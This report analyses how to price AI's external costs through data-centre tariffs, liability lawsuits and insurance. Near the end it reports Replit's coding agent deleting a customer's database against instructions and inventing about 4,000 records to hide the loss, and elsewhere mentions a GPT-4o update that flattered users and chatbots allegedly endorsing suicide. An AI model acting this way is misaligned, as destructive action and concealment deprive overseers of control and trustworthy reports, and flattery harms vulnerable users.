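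Utilities already meter water, as Faivre and Cen note, so the difficulty is setting the price. The charge should be higher in a dry summer than in a wet winter, and lower for recycled water than for drinking water. It should also apply alongside the carbon price, because cooling by evaporation usually takes less electricity than cooling without water. In a dry region, a carbon price alone may therefore encourage a company to save power by using more water.

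### Higher household bills

Data centres can raise electricity bills even when emissions do not rise. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, a utility that serves many data centres, told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centre demand. An increase like this can combine costs that call for different remedies.

Part of the increase may be a pecuniary effect, which a Pigouvian tax should leave out. If new data centres raise the price of power from 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more, and the owners of existing power stations receive that $100.

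New power lines, by contrast, can impose a true external cost because of the way the regulator divides the bill. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line that only one data centre needs, and the regulator spreads the cost over all customers in proportion to the power they use. If the data centre uses a fifth of the power, it pays $20 million and everyone else pays $80 million. The data centre's owner will ask for the line even if it is worth only $30 million to them, which wastes $70 million of steel and labour. The regulator can remove this external cost by charging the data centre the full cost of the line.

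More electricity demand does not always raise bills. The IEA compares a power system to an airline, which can lower its average fare when it reliably fills its seats. A data centre that draws steady power from a grid with spare capacity shares the grid's fixed costs with other customers. Bills are more likely to rise where the grid is already full, or where a company reserves far more capacity than it uses and the utility has to recover the cost of idle equipment from other customers.

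### Ohio's tariff for reserved capacity

In July 2025, Ohio's public utilities commission ordered the utility AEP Ohio to introduce a tariff (a set of terms for selling power) for data centres, so that other customers would not have to pay for underused investments (PUCO, 2025). The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. That period includes up to four years for the site to build up its demand, followed by eight more. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

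The terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* are slightly more lenient than the summary suggests. They apply to new sites and expansions of 25 megawatts or more, and the minimum rises with size.

| Contracted capacity | Minimum the site pays for | Share of contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

These figures apply once the site has finished building up its demand. The site must also pay for at least 85% of its highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months, which can raise the minimum, but never above 85% of the contract.

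A company that reserved 100 megawatts and never used more than 40 would still pay the demand charge on 82.5 megawatts. That gives it a strong reason to reserve only what it needs, but much less reason to save electricity afterwards, because using 30 megawatts instead of 40 would not reduce the demand charge. The tariff also has no effect on the choice between coal and solar power, so it cannot replace a carbon price.

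A data centre that fails may be unable to pay for its unused capacity, so AEP Ohio requires a guarantee or collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole contract. Companies with strong credit ratings and enough cash are exempt. A customer can't leave early until five years after its demand has built up, and must then pay another three years of minimum charges.

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others had proposed a rival settlement, which the Ohio Consumers' Counsel says would have put more of the cost on households. Manufacturers also opposed the adopted terms. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) complains that the commission had no analysis to support the minimums, and cites testimony from the association's expert that they could cost customers several billion dollars. It also quotes AEP telling investors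 that contractual minimums were raising its revenue. Revenue would rise if data centres were paying for more of the grid, but also if the utility were overcharging them. The manufacturers' objection about missing analysis is stronger, because the right minimum depends on what the reserved capacity costs.

Virginia's regulators also ordered the utility Dominion Energy in August 2026 to charge data centres directly for some transmission costs, which should shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from other customers, according to *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026). *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that Microsoft had kept open the option of challenging the order and had until November to file a formal appeal.

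Cornett, a Republican legislator, wants to give the proceeds of the electricity tax to household customers, though Senate leaders think the bill is unlikely to pass (Beyer 2026, *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill*). The payments would help households regardless of why their bills rose, but they would not stop a company from asking for a power line that costs more than it is worth, which the transmission order could do.

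## Injuries to identifiable people

Liability works best when a known person can prove a loss and trace it to a known system. For example, when a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, the harm may fall entirely on that customer, rather than being spread thinly across many people like the harm from power station smoke. The customer knows how much they lost and which company gave the advice. A tax on each conversation would charge the company for harmless conversations as well as harmful ones.

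### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. In a product liability claim, a product defect takes the place of the breach.

Jake Moffatt proved all four against Air Canada in 2024. Moffatt was flying after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after they travelled. Under the policy on another page of the airline's website, they could not, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, of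 which 651 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees.

The 651-dollar award matched what the wrong answer cost Moffatt, so it priced that one mistake accurately. But few travellers would go to a tribunal over that amount. If the chatbot had misled 50 passengers in the same way and only one had claimed, Air Canada would have paid for a fiftieth of the harm.

The duty was easy to establish in Moffatt's case because Moffatt was a customer, but it is harder to establish when another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

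Breach was simple too, because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. It is much harder to show that a developer designed a model badly. Even the developer often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that this opacity persistently disadvantages claimants, and that long supply chains make it worse. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local company is a fairly clear defendant, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

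Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 people with an illness would die within a year anyway, and bad advice from a chatbot raises that to 15. The advice caused a third of the deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is one in three. Without other evidence, every family loses and the developer pays nothing. If the advice raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60%, so every family would win and the developer would pay for all 25 deaths, though the advice caused only 15.

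Chatbot cases often have other evidence, because the conversation is recorded. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A transcript could show what the chatbot advised, but the parents would still have to prove that their daughter followed the advice and would otherwise have lived.

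### False statements about people and companies

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the story and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it made mistakes and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was careless. Walters had also conceded that he lost no money. Charging OpenAI nothing roughly matched the harm in this case, but the finding on carelessness would also have protected the company if the journalist had believed the story.

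Google faces a much larger claim over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, says it lost customers because a summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the claim at $110 million, but this is the amount the company is demanding, so it is weak evidence of the size of the harm.

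Even an accurate figure for Wolf River's lost profits could overstate the external cost, because when a customer cancels and hires another installer, much of the profit moves to that rival. Damages for the whole loss may still be justified as compensation to a defamed company. But they would be too high as a price for carelessness when the profit moves to a rival, and too low when the subject of a false summary never learns of it.

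Some people learn that an AI system has harmed them and still don't sue. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He would first have had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied, and he didn't go ahead.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.ai, an app made by Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company and Google, which had hired the company's founders. The defendants argued that a chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She also ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than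 the ideas its characters expressed, which allowed Garcia to argue that the app was defective.

No jury decided whether it was. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents do not disclose, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether the sums matched the harm. Secrecy also weakens the settlements as a price, because other developers and their insurers can only guess what the deaths cost the defendants.

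Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.ai added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Those changes suggest that the lawsuits affected the company's behaviour, although senators were also investigating it. In many American states, a claimant has to show that a safer design was practical. Federal evidence rules generally stop claimants from using later safety improvements to prove that the original product was defective, but let them use those improvements to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

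Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one bidder will pay over $32 million for the app and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and other assets, if a court approves the sales after a hearing on 7 and 8 December. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.2 million. Compensation for four deaths at that value would use up roughly the whole $52 million, even if no other creditor were paid.

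OpenAI has far more money and faces more claims. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against it, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of eight of the cases from the motion to combine them. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as a breach of duty, so a claimant who can use it doesn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done.

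The judge appointed lead lawyers for the claimants in August, and four more suits filed in October were expected to join the group. Causation is likely to be a central dispute. A developer can cite illness, family trouble or a user's earlier suicide attempts, while the families can point to what the chatbot said in the user's last hours.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, to which a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times. CSIS lists it with the Air Canada award as a loss from AI that generates false content, but the claim concerned copying. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a judge had ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which requires no permission, but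 that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

The settlement covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. That amount is based more on American copyright law than on any estimate of lost sales. The law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the author lost. Damages for 482,000 works could therefore range from about $360 million to $72 billion.

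If Anthropic would otherwise have bought one copy of each work for $30, it paid about a hundred times the value of the lost sales. That isn't necessarily excessive as a deterrent, because a developer with a one in a hundred chance of having to pay would expect piracy to cost $31 a book, about the price of buying it. Anthropic's chance of having to pay turned out to be much higher, and the settlement now gives developers a strong reason to buy their books.

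Anthropic paid for how it obtained the books, not for any income that authors may lose when readers choose machine-written text instead. It has no new reason to train on fewer books. If a publisher sold Anthropic one printed copy, which Anthropic then scanned, the author gets the royalty on that copy.

### Why strict liability discourages risky uses

Only strict liability makes a careful company pay for the harm its precautions don't prevent, so the choice of rule also affects what the company uses AI for. Suppose a company runs a health chatbot, has taken every precaution a court would require, and must now decide which questions the chatbot should answer. For each kind of question, the table gives the value of 1,000 conversations, which the company collects in full through fees, and the harm they are expected to do despite the precautions.

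| Kind of question | Value | Remaining harm | Answered under negligence? | Answered under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment times | $400 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Minor ailments | $300 | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Changing a dose | $250 | $600 | Yes | No |
| Mental health crises | $100 | $2,000 | Yes | No |

Under negligence, the company answers all four kinds of question, and its answers produce $1,050 of value and cause $2,700 of harm. It answers only the first two kinds under strict liability, which reduces the value to $700 and the harm to $100.

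A court could reach part of this result by ruling that answering people in crisis is itself negligent. But it would have to judge each use separately, and it would know less than the company about what the chatbot does well.

Strict liability can also lead companies to withdraw services that do more good than harm, because many chatbots are free or cost much less than they are worth to users. If advice on minor ailments were worth $300 to patients but brought in only $80, a strictly liable company would withdraw it to avoid paying for $100 of harm, and society would lose $200 overall. Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model that this problem does not arise.

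Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation. Strict liability also gives developers little reason to do safety research that mainly helps their competitors. Weil points out that other companies can use such research without paying for it, so he suggests prizes and subsidies.

### Paying twice for the same injury

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because they expect negligence and defects to be too hard to prove. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (abstract posted by Robinette on a legal blog) that many victims already have insurance, such as health cover, that pays for their injuries. He argues that companies that face liability buy insurance for the same injuries and add the premiums to their prices. Customers then pay for both kinds of cover, and the liability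 cover may cost them more than the extra safety is worth.

Suppose a product gives each user a 1% chance of an injury that costs $10,000 to treat, an expected loss of $100. If nobody can prove negligence, users rely on health insurance, which costs $115, including $15 for administration. Under strict liability, the company spends $10 per user on precautions, and the expected loss falls to $70. At Shavell's figure of a dollar of administration for every dollar paid out, covering that loss costs $140, which brings the total to $150 per user.

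| | Negligence that nobody can prove | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | $0 | $10 |
| Expected treatment costs | $100 | $70 |
| Administration | $15 | $70 |
| Total per user | $115 | $150 |

The precautions save more than they cost, but users still pay $35 more, assuming their health premiums fall to reflect the company's payments. If premiums don't fall, users pay up to $80.50 more for health cover of the same injuries. On these figures, strict liability is worth having only if it brings the expected loss below $52.50, which means roughly halving the injuries.

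The objection is strongest for ordinary medical bills and much weaker for losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as a damaged reputation or the death of a child. It also assumes that the people at risk pay the higher prices, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may never have bought anything from the company that runs it. Charging customers more then puts the cost on the people who benefit from the robot. A low price also encourages more deliveries, so the comparison would have to count the injuries they cause.

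### Contracts that move the bill

Whoever loses a lawsuit may be able to recover the money from a supplier, depending on their contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says that Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. The developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, which they promise to cover, but not for deaths, injuries, defamation or discrimination.

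Suppose 100 clinics each pay a developer $50,000 a year for a chatbot, and each faces a one in 40 chance of having to pay a patient $2 million. The expected loss is $50,000 per clinic, or $5 million in total. The developer could remove the risk by spending $1 million on a better model. But its contracts limit what it owes the clinics to $50,000 per injury, so it expects to pay them only $125,000 in total and has little reason to spend the $1 million. No single clinic would spend that much to avoid an expected loss of $50,000.

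The clinics can try to get round this by refusing to use the chatbot for dangerous questions, demanding better terms or choosing another developer. Coase's argument suggests that they and the developer should agree to make the improvement, since it would leave them all better off. But large customers report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are few developers to choose from. Small businesses have even less bargaining power.

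The patient never signed the contract, so its liability limit doesn't stop them from suing the developer directly. A direct suit may be the best way to make the developer pay for a fault that only it can repair, but the patient has to trace the injury through the clinic's actions to the model.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests a similar question for software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system, and alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells the tool and employers deploy it, although CSIS calls Workday a deployer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other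 applicants over 40. If Workday is liable, applicants can sue the one company that can correct the software for every employer.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products sold after that date. Claimants still have to show a defect, so the directive does not make companies liable for every injury an AI system causes.

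The directive makes that easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue an importer or representative inside it, which helps with the cross-border problem in Tran's examples.

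But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It would not cover Moffatt's lost fare, Wolf River's cancelled contracts, or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, including claims for some of these losses. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

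In the United States, liability for injuries comes mainly from state law. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, an argument similar to Air Canada's. Another California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation. At the federal level, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, proposed to classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

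State governments can also sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. A state can generally prove that a company deceived consumers without proving what caused any one death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But the penalties for deception usually depend on the number of violations, so a company could owe the same for a false promise that hurt nobody as for one that led to a death.

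## Which AI losses private insurers can cover

A company that loses a lawsuit like Moffatt's or Garcia's usually hopes its insurer will pay part of the bill. Many business policies cover such losses only because their wording doesn't mention AI. American insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI from standard policies, while a few specialists have started selling cover for it. How much the specialists can cover depends on how well AI risks meet the conditions that make a risk insurable.

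### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies them to generative AI. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Problem with generative AI |
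|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without testing, nobody can tell chance failures from systematic ones |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could pay for | Faulty code or advice could disrupt a whole industry |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Fines and copyright claims can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to show how often they happen | Records are scarce, though they should accumulate |
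| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little more about the risk than it does | It can't easily check which systems customers use, or how carefully |
| Adequate premium | A price that covers its costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small businesses |
| Acceptable limit | A maximum payment high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
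| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some output is harmful or biased |
| Legality | Cover that the law clearly allows | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues found that, by traditional standards, generative AI fails the insurability criteria for maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They found less serious problems with most of the other criteria.

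They describe the assessment as subjective. It also treats generative AI as a single risk, which makes the average loss look harder to estimate than it often is. CSIS illustrates the difficulty by comparing Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars with Anthropic's $1.5 billion, but insurers can price such different risks separately, as a fire insurer would for kitchens and oil refineries. An insurer that covered only wrong answers about fares would face a much narrower range of claims.

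Two companies can use the same AI model with very different care, so insurers that divide AI into smaller groups still need information about each customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The gap suggests that some underwriters know little about what they are insuring, although "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and underwriters may have chosen customers that manage AI better than most businesses do.

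Trout and three of the other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the insurance broker Aon.

In a February 2025 online survey by the Geneva Association (2025), over 90% of respondents saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks. The survey covered 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions for businesses, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. About half said they would pay 10% to 20% more than their organisation's current insurance costs, and over 15% said they would pay even more, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025).

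These figures probably overstate demand among businesses in general. Every respondent's organisation already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, and saying yes didn't commit them to buying anything. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high. They also found more demand among companies that had suffered severe AI failures, which is a warning sign of adverse selection.

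### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. Total losses average $100 million a year, whether they have separate causes or the same one.

If the losses are independent, about ten companies claim in a typical year. Total claims fall between $40 million and $160 million in about 96 years out of 100, so the insurer can plan for them. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and only a failure of that model can cause the loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining one.

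That difference affects the premium because the insurer needs enough money to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose it must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and investors want an extra 5% a year on the money they put at risk.

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $190 million | $10 billion |
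| Amount above the average loss | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money at 5% | $4.5 million | $495 million |
| Premium per policy, before administration | $104,500 | $595,000 |

A company that spends $1 million a year on insurance and would pay $100,000 to $200,000 more could afford the policy at $104,500 but not the one at $595,000. Selling more policies makes total losses more predictable relative to premiums if the losses are independent, but if one cause can trigger them all, doubling the number of policies just doubles the worst-case loss to $20 billion.

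Even a small shared risk can cause this problem. Suppose each company has a 0.9% chance of a loss from its own mistakes and a 0.1% chance of one from a failure of the shared model. The model accounts for only a tenth of the average loss, but the worst case is still at least $10 billion. An insurer could exclude failures of the model and cover the rest, which Trout and colleagues consider the most workable approach for now. This exclusion leaves customers without cover for the failures they can do least to prevent. It also requires good records to establish whether a wrong answer came from the developer's model or the customer's setup.

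Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, says insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Many companies can switch to another developer's model if theirs stops working, but that doesn't help if nobody notices that the answers are wrong.

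Changes in the law can also make losses correlated. If a court decides that companies owe damages for a kind of AI error for which they previously owed nothing, the expected cost of thousands of policies rises on the same day. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

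Insurers already carry much of the risk from AI without charging for it. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither included nor excluded AI by name, which insurers call silent cover.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which publishes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

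- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could therefore remove a company's cover if its chatbot defamed someone, but CG 35 08 would not. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. CSIS reports that one proposed by W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover because a claimant wrongly blamed AI.

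More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, got approval but said it had no current plans to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. This will become clearer as policies come up for renewal. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed that ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

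In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI risks, but some may find that it does not.

CSIS also uses a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy to show how far insurers have withdrawn cover. About 80% of the combinations have no cover. The table is useful for finding these gaps, but it is poor evidence that insurers' withdrawal caused them. Jia and colleagues adapted it from a 2023 analysis by Aon, made before the ISO exclusions existed. Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with AI, since a policy covering claims by employees wouldn't normally pay for a product recall, whatever caused it.

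### Specialist policies and developers' own cover

Specialist policies list the AI failures they cover. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million per customer for losses from failures such as false answers and poor performance. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different kind of policy, which pays if the AI system misses a target agreed with the customer, such as a maximum error rate.

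Other insurers have added AI risks to existing policies. In 2024 AXA XL began offering an extension to its cyber insurance that covers contaminated training data, use of material without the necessary rights, and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. The extension applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a shop that uses ChatGPT may not qualify.

A limit of $25 million is ample for a company that expects claims like Moffatt's, but not for a large developer. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times as much, and CSIS reports that Anthropic paid it from its own funds.

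Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its owner. A captive can set money aside for future claims, but it doesn't by itself transfer the loss to anyone else. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and the captive paid it out in damages, OpenAI's owners would still be $1 billion poorer. The captive could buy its own insurance, but it would then need the outside insurers whose limits had been too low.

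### Testing a system before pricing it

An insurer with few past claims to go on can test the customer's system. Trout and colleagues recommend starting with how the customer uses it: whether it acts or only makes recommendations, what data it can reach, and who checks its work. The insurer, or a firm it hires, then gives the system realistic tasks and counts the errors. Testers also try to make it fail, for example by tricking it into revealing private data, to find out how much damage it could do. If several agents work together, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others spread the mistake.

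To set the premium, the insurer multiplies the chance of an error by its likely cost and by how much the customer uses the system. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that the same failure will affect other customers, then adds its own costs and profit.

Suppose an airline's chatbot has a million conversations about refunds each year, and makes 20 false promises in 10,000 test conversations. That suggests 2,000 false promises a year. If one in ten leads to a $500 claim, the expected loss is $100,000. Adding 20% for shared failures raises this to $120,000. If the insurer's costs and profit make up a fifth of the premium, the premium is $150,000. A safeguard that halved the errors would reduce the premium to $75,000, so the airline would gain by installing one that cost less than $75,000 a year.

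The test measures only the error rate, so the insurer has to estimate the number and cost of claims from other evidence, such as what happens when human staff give customers wrong information. That works quite well for refunds, because a false promise costs the airline the same whether an AI or an employee makes it.

Tests are much less useful for rare, serious errors. If a health chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding one. If the testers find none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 300 in a million, in which case a premium based on one in a million would be far too low. Deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail may uncover dangerous answers, but they don't show how often ordinary users would receive them.

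Insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare events well with little data. According to Trout and colleagues, American nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found this was roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. But nuclear insurers employed engineers to inspect the reactors, and reactors change much more slowly than AI systems.

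The length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so they recommend repeating the tests. AIUC's safety standard requires them every quarter. The company has a commercial interest in persuading other insurers and their customers to adopt that standard.

Customers may also use AI much more during the policy. AIUC estimates that recorded incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew 4.5-fold each year. Over those two years, incidents per use fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents still quadrupled. An insurer that based premiums on a customer's revenue could have faced far more claims without collecting much more money. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy, but the calculation is a good argument for basing premiums on use.

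### From car crashes to catastrophes

Vehicle crashes are among the easiest AI losses to insure. Insurers have long records of what crashes cost, and a broken leg costs about as much to treat whether a person or a computer was driving. But insurers also need to know how often driverless cars crash, and a software update could change that rate across a whole fleet at once.

Systems with a narrow job and a measurable error rate are also insurable. Munich Re, for example, covers the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after doing its own evaluation of the tool. Jia and colleagues consider older AI systems, which classify things or make predictions, easier to insure than generative AI because the older systems have better-defined tasks.

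Mistakes by general-purpose chatbots and agents could become insurable if insurers had better records. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database after being told not to change anything, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Insurers would want to know how often such failures happen and how much they cost. But companies often settle claims in secret, public databases rarely include costs, and an agent can produce plausible wrong answers for months before anyone notices.

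Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims data and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Audits could also help insurers by checking that customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks has existed since the late 1990s, yet it covers only 28% of an insured business's losses from an average breach, which is a reason to expect these measures to succeed only partly.

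Reporting cannot produce a record of past losses for disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware against a large cloud provider. Since 2017, the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers in the relevant lines of business to take part. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the Treasury only $4 million to $7 million a year.

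An AI version could show that hundreds of apparently separate policies depend on the same company. But it would estimate only the size of the loss, and an insurer also needs to know how likely the loss is. A $10 billion loss adds $10 million to the total annual premium if it is expected once in a thousand years, and $1 billion if it is expected once in ten years.

Some losses would be too large for private insurers even if insurers could estimate them. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues judged that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They put the limit at roughly $50 billion, and expect only partial cover even below that. For comparison, they estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost it about $150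 billion in today's money. For losses above $50 billion, they expect governments to provide most of the money, and industry pools and capital markets to provide some of the rest.

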